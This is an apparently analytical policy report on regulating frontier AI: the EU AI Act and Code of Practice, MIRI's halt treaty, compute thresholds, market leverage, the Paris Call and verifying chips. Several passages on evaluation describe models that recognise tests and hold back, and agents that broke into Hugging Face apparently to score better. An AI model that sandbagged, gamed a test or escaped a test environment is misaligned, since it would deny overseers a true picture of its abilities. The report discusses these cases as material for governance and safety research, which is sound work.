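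Even these figures overstate how many questions test for dangerous capabilities. Almost all the questions counted under manipulation are about factual errors and bias, and only 642 test whether a model can manipulate or deceive anyone. Just 17 questions directly test knowledge of the four kinds of weapon. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 are counted because they concern "misalignment". Most of those test knowledge of ethical theories, often with questions from philosophy exams, and a model that knows these theories might still ignore an order to shut down. Without the 813, only 31 questions on loss of control remain, or about one in 6,300 of all the questions. None of the 194,955 questions tests whether a model can evade oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

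Developers may still test for these abilities in other ways. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that two of the five developers they reviewed report using, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests from organisations such as METR. Multiple-choice questions would be a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself anyway. But the paper shows that a company can't meet the Code's requirements with high scores on well-known benchmarks, and that the public can learn very little about loss of control from those scores.

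### Why a test result makes an awkward trigger

More useful tests give the model tools and a realistic task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. But according to Scholefield and colleagues, people in the field generally regard evaluation as an immature science, or even an art. Slightly rewording a prompt can change the result a lot. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model because of a bad result, the company could reword the prompts, get a better result and present both results in court.

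Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer every question about virology and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. On this view, a regulator who relies on simple tests will raise many false alarms but miss few real dangers.

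Tests can be relied on to reveal dangerous capabilities only if they show the best the model can do. A model might do badly because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time, or because it recognised the test and held back. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that cut pollution only during emissions tests. Engineers wrote that software, so investigators could eventually find it, but nobody can read the numbers inside an AI model well enough to do the same. The Code tells signatories to consider whether a model is hiding its abilities, but it can't supply a reliable method for finding out. Prandi and colleagues add that safety training may teach a model to refuse harmful requests in obvious tests while leaving deeper problems in place.

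The 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get a better result, at least behaved as if they were being graded. The incident also showed that realistic tests can be dangerous. To find out whether a model can hack real systems, testers have to give it a chance to try, and a model skilled enough to concern them may also be able to escape the test environment.

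More capable models also exceed what the tests can measure. Suppose the hardest task in a hacking test takes a skilled person ten hours. A model that completes it might also manage a twelve-hour task or a thousand-hour one, and the testers can't tell which. They need harder tasks, which take longer to write and run, while the developer is already training the next model.

The AI Office has begun to work out who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. When the Commission invited experts to such a workshop, it called these requirements critical for the credibility of the Code's evaluations. They concern the testers whom companies use under the Code, not experts whom the Commission appoints itself. The workshop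 report isn't binding, but the Office can cite it when a company hires a tester who lacks independence.

In another notice, the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office asked experts about "embedded evaluations", which presumably means outside testers working inside the company. These testers could spot a new ability during training, when stopping is still fairly easy.

When the European Commission tests a model itself, it can now tell the provider which tools and parts of the model it needs, by when, and how fast the connection must be. Speed matters because a tester limited to a hundred prompts a day will find far fewer ways round the safeguards than an attacker who can try a hundred thousand.

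### Three lines in training compute

A compute limit avoids most of these arguments because nobody has to find out what a model can do. The Act's duties begin at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while MIRI's proposal requires approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> and sets a ban at 10<sup>24</sup>. The data centre in the earlier examples would take 29 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and about 42 minutes to reach 10<sup>22</sup>.

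*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, at 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and describes the model as near the state of the art in August 2025. That much compute is three times MIRI's limit but less than a third of the Act's threshold. So a year after the Act entered into force, a company could get close to the best models in the world without triggering the presumption of systemic risk.

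MIRI defends fixed numerical limits with examples from arms control. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground, which left less room for dispute than a ban on "excessive" tests would have. But developers can train more capable models with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP every year, whereas a 150-kiloton bomb is no more destructive now than it was in 1974.

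### How fast the lines erode

The lines erode because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, which is called algorithmic progress. MIRI's figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. In general, if the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that once took *C* operations will take

*C* ÷ *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

after *t* years. It will take a tenth as many after 1 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(*r*) years. For a threefold fall that is 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years, and for a sixfold fall 1 ÷ 0.778, or about 1.3 years.

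| Fall in required compute each year | Years from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Years from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 24 | 72 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 17 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 3.9 |

The threefold figure is an average for past language models, and progress may be faster or slower for other abilities. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone brought about as much progress as nearly two years at that average rate.

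As the AI Act's compute threshold erodes, developers can build models as dangerous as today's without reaching it. The first model with a new ability will probably still come from a very large training run, so the AI Office should hear about it. Models that match it a few years later might fall below the threshold, but by then the Office would know what to look for, and the Commission could lower the threshold. The slow procedure for lowering it isn't a serious obstacle, because at the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by only about a quarter during the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object.

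The Commission might also want to *raise* the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, including some that are well behind the leaders. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5–15 providers would have duties on systemic risk. If fifty did, the AI Office's safety unit would have less than one staff member per provider. Raising the threshold would keep the list of providers short, but catching efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 would require lowering it. The Commission will therefore probably have to rely increasingly on its power to designate models below the threshold, which again requires somebody to recognise the danger.

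Erosion is a bigger problem for a halt, because the halt might have to last for decades. MIRI proposes banning the research that causes it. The figures in the table suggest that this ban would have to be very effective. If it cut algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, an ability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would come within the permitted range in less than six years. Even at 1.1-fold a year, this would take only 24 years.

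The limit on unregistered chips would also need to shrink. To give the same protection at the threefold rate, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and one after two and a half years.

MIRI's draft includes a way to notice such changes. Inspectors could ask for copies of models trained in the monitored range, test their capabilities and adjust the limits. If a model showed worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body could pause that training run or every run of its kind. This safeguard is sensible, but it means the halt treaty also depends partly on testing.

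### Computation after training and small models

A compute threshold covers training, but a model also uses computation each time someone runs it, which researchers call inference. Someone can get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per parameter for each token it produces. If a thousand copies of a model with 100 billion parameters each write a million tokens about one problem, they use

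2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

That is one fifty-thousandth of the Act's threshold, so a group that could not afford to train a leading model might still afford to run one with much more compute than usual.

Neither the AI Act nor MIRI's draft treaty counts inference, the computation customers use to run a trained model. The draft defines training as changing a model's parameters, and its list of restricted methods leaves out techniques such as better prompting. People could therefore keep making existing models more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without breaking the training limits. MIRI acknowledges that its plan relies too heavily on training if models keep improving this way. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include inference at all. Including it would be hard because nobody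 knows in advance how much computation people will use on one problem.

The Act and a conditional treaty can, in principle, deal with inference more easily. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tools when designating it, and an institute can test a model with as many copies as it can pay for. But the test will understate the danger if an attacker can pay for more copies.

A specialised model that works only with proteins may become dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules currently don't cover models like ESM3, whatever their size. MIRI's limits apply to any kind of model, but a developer of a risky protein model would very likely ask for the exemption for medical technology. Cutting the general limit a hundredfold to cover such models would also cover many harmless ones. A separate, lower limit for models trained on biological data would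 make more sense under either the Act or a treaty.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Regulators can make two kinds of mistake, and making fewer of one usually means making more of the other. A simple rule for the trade-off is to stop a model when the probability of disaster times the damage exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose a pause costs €10 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs €10 trillion. Then it is worth pausing if the probability of disaster is above

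€10 billion ÷ €10 trillion = 1 in 1,000.

If every model an institute paused carried a risk just above that line, about 999 in 1,000 pauses would turn out to have been unnecessary. The institute would still have been right to order them all, but its government would probably lose patience after the second or third. False alarms are therefore a political danger for a conditional treaty. Officials who know that another unnecessary pause could end the treaty will want stronger evidence next time, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous model.

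Even so, missing a danger is a worse error than raising a false alarm under both the conditional treaty and the AI Act, since both let developers go ahead unless somebody objects. False alarms do fairly little harm under the Act, because a company with a harmless model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP must test it and write reports but can still sell it. If the company and the AI Office both miss a danger, the model goes on sale.

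MIRI's treaty would err mainly in the opposite direction, because it bans every large new model, including any that would have been harmless and useful. Nobody could build those models to show that the limit was too strict, so the mistake would be hard to correct. The treaty would also miss some dangers, mostly in secret projects, existing models and small models that become more capable as methods improve.

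Scholefield and colleagues note that people may respond only once there is evidence of concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents. Reporting is a reasonable way to learn about hacking or help with weapons, because a small incident may come before a large one and a developer can often add safeguards after a near miss. For those risks, evaluation looks better than a compute limit, despite its faults. It looks much worse for loss of control, where the public tests are thinnest, a capable model has the most reason to hide what it can do, and the first serious miss could do irreversible harm. Anyone who thinks such a model could arrive within a few years has good reason to prefer a compute limit, even one that stops many harmless projects.

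## Whether the European market gives leverage over American and Chinese developers

The EU has to apply its rules mostly to foreign companies, because American and Chinese developers make the most capable models. A virus made in Texas with a model's help could reach Europe even if the model was never sold there. The Act therefore protects Europeans from a catastrophe only if it changes what developers do in their own countries.

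### The law's reach and the Brussels effect

Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative has to keep the model's documents for ten years, cooperate with the AI Office, and resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, but it doesn't guarantee that the provider will pay a fine. American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so the Commission would struggle to get money from a company with no assets in Europe.

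The hope that EU rules will change conduct elsewhere rests on what the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to follow its rules there, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Apple switched iPhones to USB-C worldwide when an EU law was about to require it, because making two designs would have been inconvenient. But when another EU law made Apple accept rival app stores in 2024, it did so only for users in the EU, because software is easy to vary by country.

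AI models have features of both cases. A developer normally trains a model once for the whole world, so removing a dangerous ability in training removes it for everyone. Testing and security are also hard to divide by region, because a test result holds in every country and a thief who steals the weights can use them anywhere. Filters, release dates and the list of approved customers are much easier to vary. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for the Act's duties on evaluation and cybersecurity. It should be weakest if the Commission orders a company to restrict or withdraw a model, because the company could obey in Europe and carry on elsewhere.

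Foreign governments might also copy the law. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that European policymakers hoped for this, and that the Council called the Act a possible "global standard". The Act has provided some inspiration in India, particularly its risk tiers and its central authority. Some civil society groups in South Africa are wary of following European rules uncritically, and China has written its own safety framework. Little of this concerns the Act's duties on systemic risk, which matter mainly in the few countries where companies build models that pose such risk.

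### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 names. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did Europe's Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one that matters for catastrophic risk, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act.

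No large Chinese developer was listed as a signatory of the Code. One of them, Zhipu AI, had signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so Chinese companies don't refuse such documents on principle. They may have seen less to gain from the Code because it helps a company deal with a regulator it expects to face.

The signatures are only modest evidence of leverage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so signing partly committed them to what they were doing anyway. Better evidence would be a test or safeguard that a company adopted worldwide because the Code required it. The public is unlikely to learn of one, because companies send their most detailed reports to the AI Office in confidence.

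### Models that Europeans got late or not at all

Companies withheld or delayed some products in Europe in 2025. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU that February, nearly twelve weeks after releasing it in America. In April, Meta released its Llama 4 models under a licence that didn't let people and companies based in the EU use them directly, although Europeans could use products that contained them. Both launches came before the Act's duties for models applied. When Meta made a similar decision earlier, it blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulation, and its main dispute at the time was about using Europeans' data for training.

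OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe as part of its general launch on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties took effect. This suggests the Act did little to delay flagship models, although the Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026. The period since then is a better test, but it is still short.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a Trump administration order to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron publicly pleaded for access. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

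This episode weakens the EU's bargaining position. Security experts wanted Mythos because it finds software flaws that defenders can then repair. A threat to ban a model isn't very credible when European leaders have just asked for more access to it, and an American government could respond to a ban by withholding other models. But Macron also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. If he is right, American companies need foreign customers' trust, which gives Europe some leverage.

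### American state laws that resemble the Code

Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, thinks Europe and the United States are converging anyway. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports her view that Europe regulates in advance while the United States gets similar protections through state laws and the courts. She said this at a G20 meeting where the American government was urging other countries not to write new AI rules.

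Lawsuits are a poor substitute when the harm is a catastrophe. Stan's American example is a settlement in which Meta agreed to limit teenagers' time on its apps, after years in which many of them had already used those apps heavily. State laws on frontier AI are a closer match for the Code:

| | AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
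| Safety framework | Full version goes to the AI Office | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start of duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

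A company could write one framework and adapt it for all three, which makes compliance cheaper. The similarities may come from frameworks that the companies had already written, since the Code and the state laws all borrow from them, so they don't show that the states copied Europe.

The state laws have weaker enforcement, since a $1 million fine is trivial for a large developer and neither state can order a model off the market as the Commission can. But California has authority over companies that work there even if they never sell anything in Europe, so SB 53 can cover in-house models that the AI Act does not.

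### What a fine, a delay and a lost market would cost

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU. Its new flagship model should bring in a quarter of its sales everywhere. These shares are invented, but they are enough to compare the incentives:

| Event | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% × $20 billion | $600 million |
| Delaying the flagship worldwide for a week | 25% × $20 billion ÷ 52 | $96 million |
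| Delaying it only in the EU for a week | 25% × $4 billion ÷ 52 | $19 million |
| Withdrawing it from the EU for a year | 25% × $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Losing the whole EU market for a year | 20% × $20 billion | $4 billion |

The maximum fine equals the sales from about six weeks of a worldwide delay. If the company thinks it has a one in three chance of getting that fine, the expected cost is $200 million, or about two weeks of sales. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip a safety test that would delay the launch by two months, but it would run one that took three days.

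Losing the European market is a much bigger threat, because the company would lose sales worth nearly seven times the maximum fine every year. If half of its European revenue is profit, leaving would still cost it $2 billion a year, more than three times the sales it would lose from a six-week worldwide delay every year. Very few companies of this kind would leave Europe to avoid safety tests.

The Commission's leverage thus comes mainly from its power to restrict or withdraw models, and fines add less. Paying a fine doesn't exempt a company from complying, because the Commission can order it to act and fine it again if it refuses. The power to restrict or withdraw models gives leverage only if companies believe the Commission would use it, and the Commission has not yet done so.

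These figures understate how much fines would hurt some companies, because the 3% applies to total turnover. Meta's turnover was about $164.5 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so its maximum fine on that turnover would be about $4.9 billion. Meta therefore has a lot at risk, even though it refused to sign the Code. A young laboratory with almost no sales would face a maximum fine of €15 million.

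All of these sums look small to a company that thinks it is in a race to build superintelligence, so the EU would have the least leverage when the company most needed to slow down. If investors valued the company at $1 trillion and falling behind a rival cut that by 5%, the loss would be $50 billion, more than eighty times the maximum fine.

### Projects that don't need European customers

The EU can't use the threat of lost sales to influence a developer that doesn't sell in Europe. When Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues started the American company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they announced that their first product would be a safe superintelligence and that they would sell nothing before then. A company that kept to such a plan could do its most dangerous work without placing a model on the EU market. The threat would also fail against a secret government project, because an American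 or Chinese defence ministry developing a weapon would have no European customers to lose.

The European market gives the EU more leverage over some Chinese developers than others. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, also sells to Europeans through its shopping site AliExpress, so a large fine could hurt it. DeepSeek has much less to lose. Italy's privacy regulator acted against its chatbot in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights and run the models themselves. A European ban on a model with open weights would mostly stop businesses from using it openly and would do little to stop criminals.

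Market leverage can therefore make commercial developers more careful with the models they sell, which addresses much of the danger from misuse. It does much less about superintelligence, which a developer could build in-house without selling it, and almost nothing about a race between governments.

### Pooling several markets

Europe would have more influence if other countries made the same demands. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. They want middle powers (countries with some economic and diplomatic weight that aren't superpowers) to let AI companies into their combined market only if the companies meet agreed safety requirements. These would include mandatory tests before release and independent audits. The countries they name are India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU.

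Together, the five countries outside the EU have roughly three fifths of the EU's economic output. If the developer in the example earned money in proportion to output, it would have $4 billion of sales at risk in the EU and $2.4 billion in the five countries, for a total of $6.4 billion, or almost a third of its turnover. It would also find it harder to withhold a model from all of these countries than from the EU alone, and the US government would have to retaliate against several allies at once.

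The countries could also share the work. LaForge and Orr suggest joint testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents, which would help the AI Office's small safety unit. If Japanese experts tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons and British experts tested how well it could hack, the AI Office could focus on checking the results.

Their proposal goes further than the AI Act. If models had to pass a test to enter the market, officials would have to approve each one before it went on sale, and the EU would probably need to amend the Act to give them that power. A weaker version would not need an amendment. Each country could require what the Code already asks for and accept the others' findings as evidence.

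Pooling also gives every member a reason to cheat. A country that quietly dropped the requirements could get new models earlier and attract investment, while its neighbours' tests still made those models safer. Some of the proposed members are also drawing closer to the United States. On 15 November, India, Japan and South Korea signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. One of its proposed working groups will deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks", according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). The European Commission, Germany and the Netherlands were expected to sign too, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

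A country can both protect chip factories and demand safety tests, so the declaration doesn't rule out a pooled market. But governments that depend on the United States for chips may be reluctant to shut out its most valuable companies.

### The Paris Call

Macron has proposed something similar. On 9 November 2026 he hosted a meeting that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and it calls for a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, "building on existing frameworks".

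ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the commitments in more detail. Evaluations should focus particularly on cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, which are three of the four risks in the EU's Code. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public database and improve their warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to give qualified independent experts access and to provide ways to interrupt their models. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

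The leaders of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call on 10 November. So did four research and civil society groups and ten companies, which Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Macron later told a UN summit in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signatories on 10 November, although the American treasury secretary had taken part in the meeting.

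Stanciuc also reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the Call as too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement". A company that broke its promise would face some embarrassment but no fine.

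That would change if access to markets depended on agreeing to the Call's principles, as Macron argued it should in his message to the Barbados summit. He can't impose this condition in France by himself, because the Act exists partly to stop member states from putting up their own barriers to AI, and only the Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Yet the German news agency dpa-AFX found no official EU representatives on the list of participants in Paris and asked, in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, whether Macron was bypassing the EU. Until the Commission takes part, the Call has no regulator to enforce its promises, and the Commission's orders under the Act apply only within the EU.

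Joining the two would be fairly simple on paper. The signatories would first agree on how to test a model for, say, help with growing a virus. The AI Office could then add that method to the Code, since Article 56 already requires it to take international approaches into account. A provider that followed the method could use its results as evidence for regulators in the EU, Canada and Norway. A provider that refused would have to convince the AI Office that its own method was as good, and could be fined or lose access to the EU market if it failed. Canada and Norway would need their own laws to do the same.

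Europe would then use the Act to carry out its share of an international agreement, much as it already does for the Council of Europe's convention. The Commission would have to accept standards that it had not written alone, and other governments would have to accept that Brussels had the strongest penalties. The condition of entry would also have to be that independent experts had tested a developer's models and that the developer had acted on the results. Signing the Paris Call's principles would not be enough, because almost any developer could do that, including one that tested its models badly.

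## Whether a pact could be agreed, verified and kept

The United States and China build most of the leading models, and neither signed the Paris Call. A treaty on extreme risk would achieve little without them. Their governments now talk to each other about AI, but neither has offered to limit what its own companies build.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they set up regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China calls them an AI dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the American name doesn't mean the two sides are discussing superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

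Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful groundwork for a conditional treaty.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the promise once as covering "any military decisions" and once as only major operations. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version but probably not the second. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a vaguer account, quoted in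 Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Promises like these make an accidental war a little less likely, but they don't limit the training of AI models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough. Xi and Trump expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

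On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026). At home he has relied on a voluntary accord that he and six technology executives signed in September. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation.

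A halt treaty is therefore out of reach for now. A narrower deal may be possible, because Trump has been willing to bargain with Xi directly. A pact run by a council of two governments, as in MIRI's draft, might suit him better than one run by the UN, but someone would first have to persuade him that he needs a pact.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further. On 23 November, at the Barbados summit to which Macron had sent his message, he asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He wanted comparable tests, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, without assuming that one model would suit every country, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned the Security Council about AI's risks in September, according to the Associated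 Press.

The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, had a different emphasis, urging governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that poorer countries could share. Many governments evidently worry about missing out on AI as well as about its dangers. They might well agree on a UN framework for testing and incident reports by late 2027, but a framework that limited training would need American consent, which Trump has refused in advance.

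### Finding and counting chips

Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes combining many methods, because each misses something:

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Where new chips went | Governments already use them for export controls, but smugglers get round them |
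| Electricity and satellite data | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now, but weak for small sites |
| Visits and serial-number checks | Whether declared chips are still there | Usable now if states allow access |
| Rerunning declared calculations | Whether an operator told the truth about its work | Unproven between rival states |
| Tamper-resistant devices on chips | Whether a chip is training a model or only running one | Still in development |

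Electricity is a good example of a method that works only at scale. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of servers and cooling. The 10,000-chip data centre from the earlier examples would need about 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes, and plenty of factories use more. It would reach MIRI's limit after

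10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>17</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. An intelligence agency might still find the site through purchase records or an informant, but the electricity bill alone wouldn't give it away.

Counting declared chips is much easier. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly moves 1% of them elsewhere. Inspectors who pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have a chance of

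1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

of finding at least one missing. This assumes that nobody can forge the numbers or move chips back in time. It also only works for chips on the list, since a chip that the country never declared can't go missing. A government can show inspectors what it has, but it can't easily show that it has nothing else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, counts this problem with negative claims among the main challenges, though it thinks verification may be workable.

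MIRI believes its treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. That is plausible only because the draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Less intrusive methods would be easier to agree on, but most don't exist yet.

Chip tracking may also get harder if Chinese factories replace American suppliers, because inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count chips at each factory. Bessent says China has ordered few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, although he thinks it is many years behind. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip limits again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

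### Checking research

Inspectors would find it hard to track a better training method, because it isn't a physical object and uses no electricity until someone tries it. A researcher can memorize it, take it to another country and test it on a few chips. Inspectors would also have to judge what research is for. A method that trains a medical model faster may work just as well for a chatbot, and the researcher may not know that at the start.

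MIRI would ban the riskiest research and stop people from publishing it. "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would do almost the opposite. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's summary by hardlyworking1, the plan would require the leading companies to publish their algorithms under a regime called "Total Research Transparency". Regulators in both countries could then see what everyone was doing and stop whatever looked dangerous, but a secret project would also get the best methods. MIRI's ban would keep those methods from a secret project, but it would require policing scientists.

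Under either plan, whistleblowers are probably the best hope of finding secret research. If a project employs 300 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With ten people, it is less than 10%. Both figures would be lower in a country that jails whistleblowers. A large secret programme would therefore be fairly risky for a government to run, while a small group with a good idea might go unnoticed for years.

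### What happened under the weapons treaties

| Treaty | Inspections | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | International inspectors visit the nuclear sites of members without nuclear weapons | Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| New START, 2011–2026 | The United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year | Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed |
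| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Routine visits, and surprise inspections if a member asks | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used sarin after joining |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | None | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while it was a member |

Inspections clearly help, but they tend to miss what a state hasn't declared. After the discovery in Iraq, the nuclear inspectors' agency wrote rules that let them look further, but states can choose whether to accept them. The chemical weapons treaty already let members request surprise inspections of undeclared sites, yet none did in its first 25 years, partly because a mistaken accusation would have been embarrassing. MIRI's draft requires access within 24 hours, but that is of little use if states are afraid to request inspections.

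Chips resemble uranium, since both are scarce and come from a few large plants. AI research is more like biology, where the same small laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. If a treaty limited chips and merely banned research, its chip limits might therefore work about as well as the nuclear treaty, and its research ban as badly as the biological weapons treaty.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

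Even a treaty with good inspectors might not last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model to ask how long the United States and China could keep a pause if each was tempted to cheat. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader, which economists call diffusion. If the leader stops, the time the follower needs to catch up is

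*T* = ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*) ÷ *δ*,

where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. There is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. In Gan's main example, which also lets research speed up over time, a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months.

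The difficulty is that both countries stop building more capable models but keep installing chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A secret project that starts two years into the pause must make as much progress as one that starts on the first day, but it has many more chips. It therefore finishes sooner, which leaves the other country less time to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

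Each country then decides whether cheating is worthwhile. Gan gives a race a value of 1.0, a pause that both countries keep 2.5, and a secret advance that goes unanswered 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. With a probability *p* of that happening, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2*p*.

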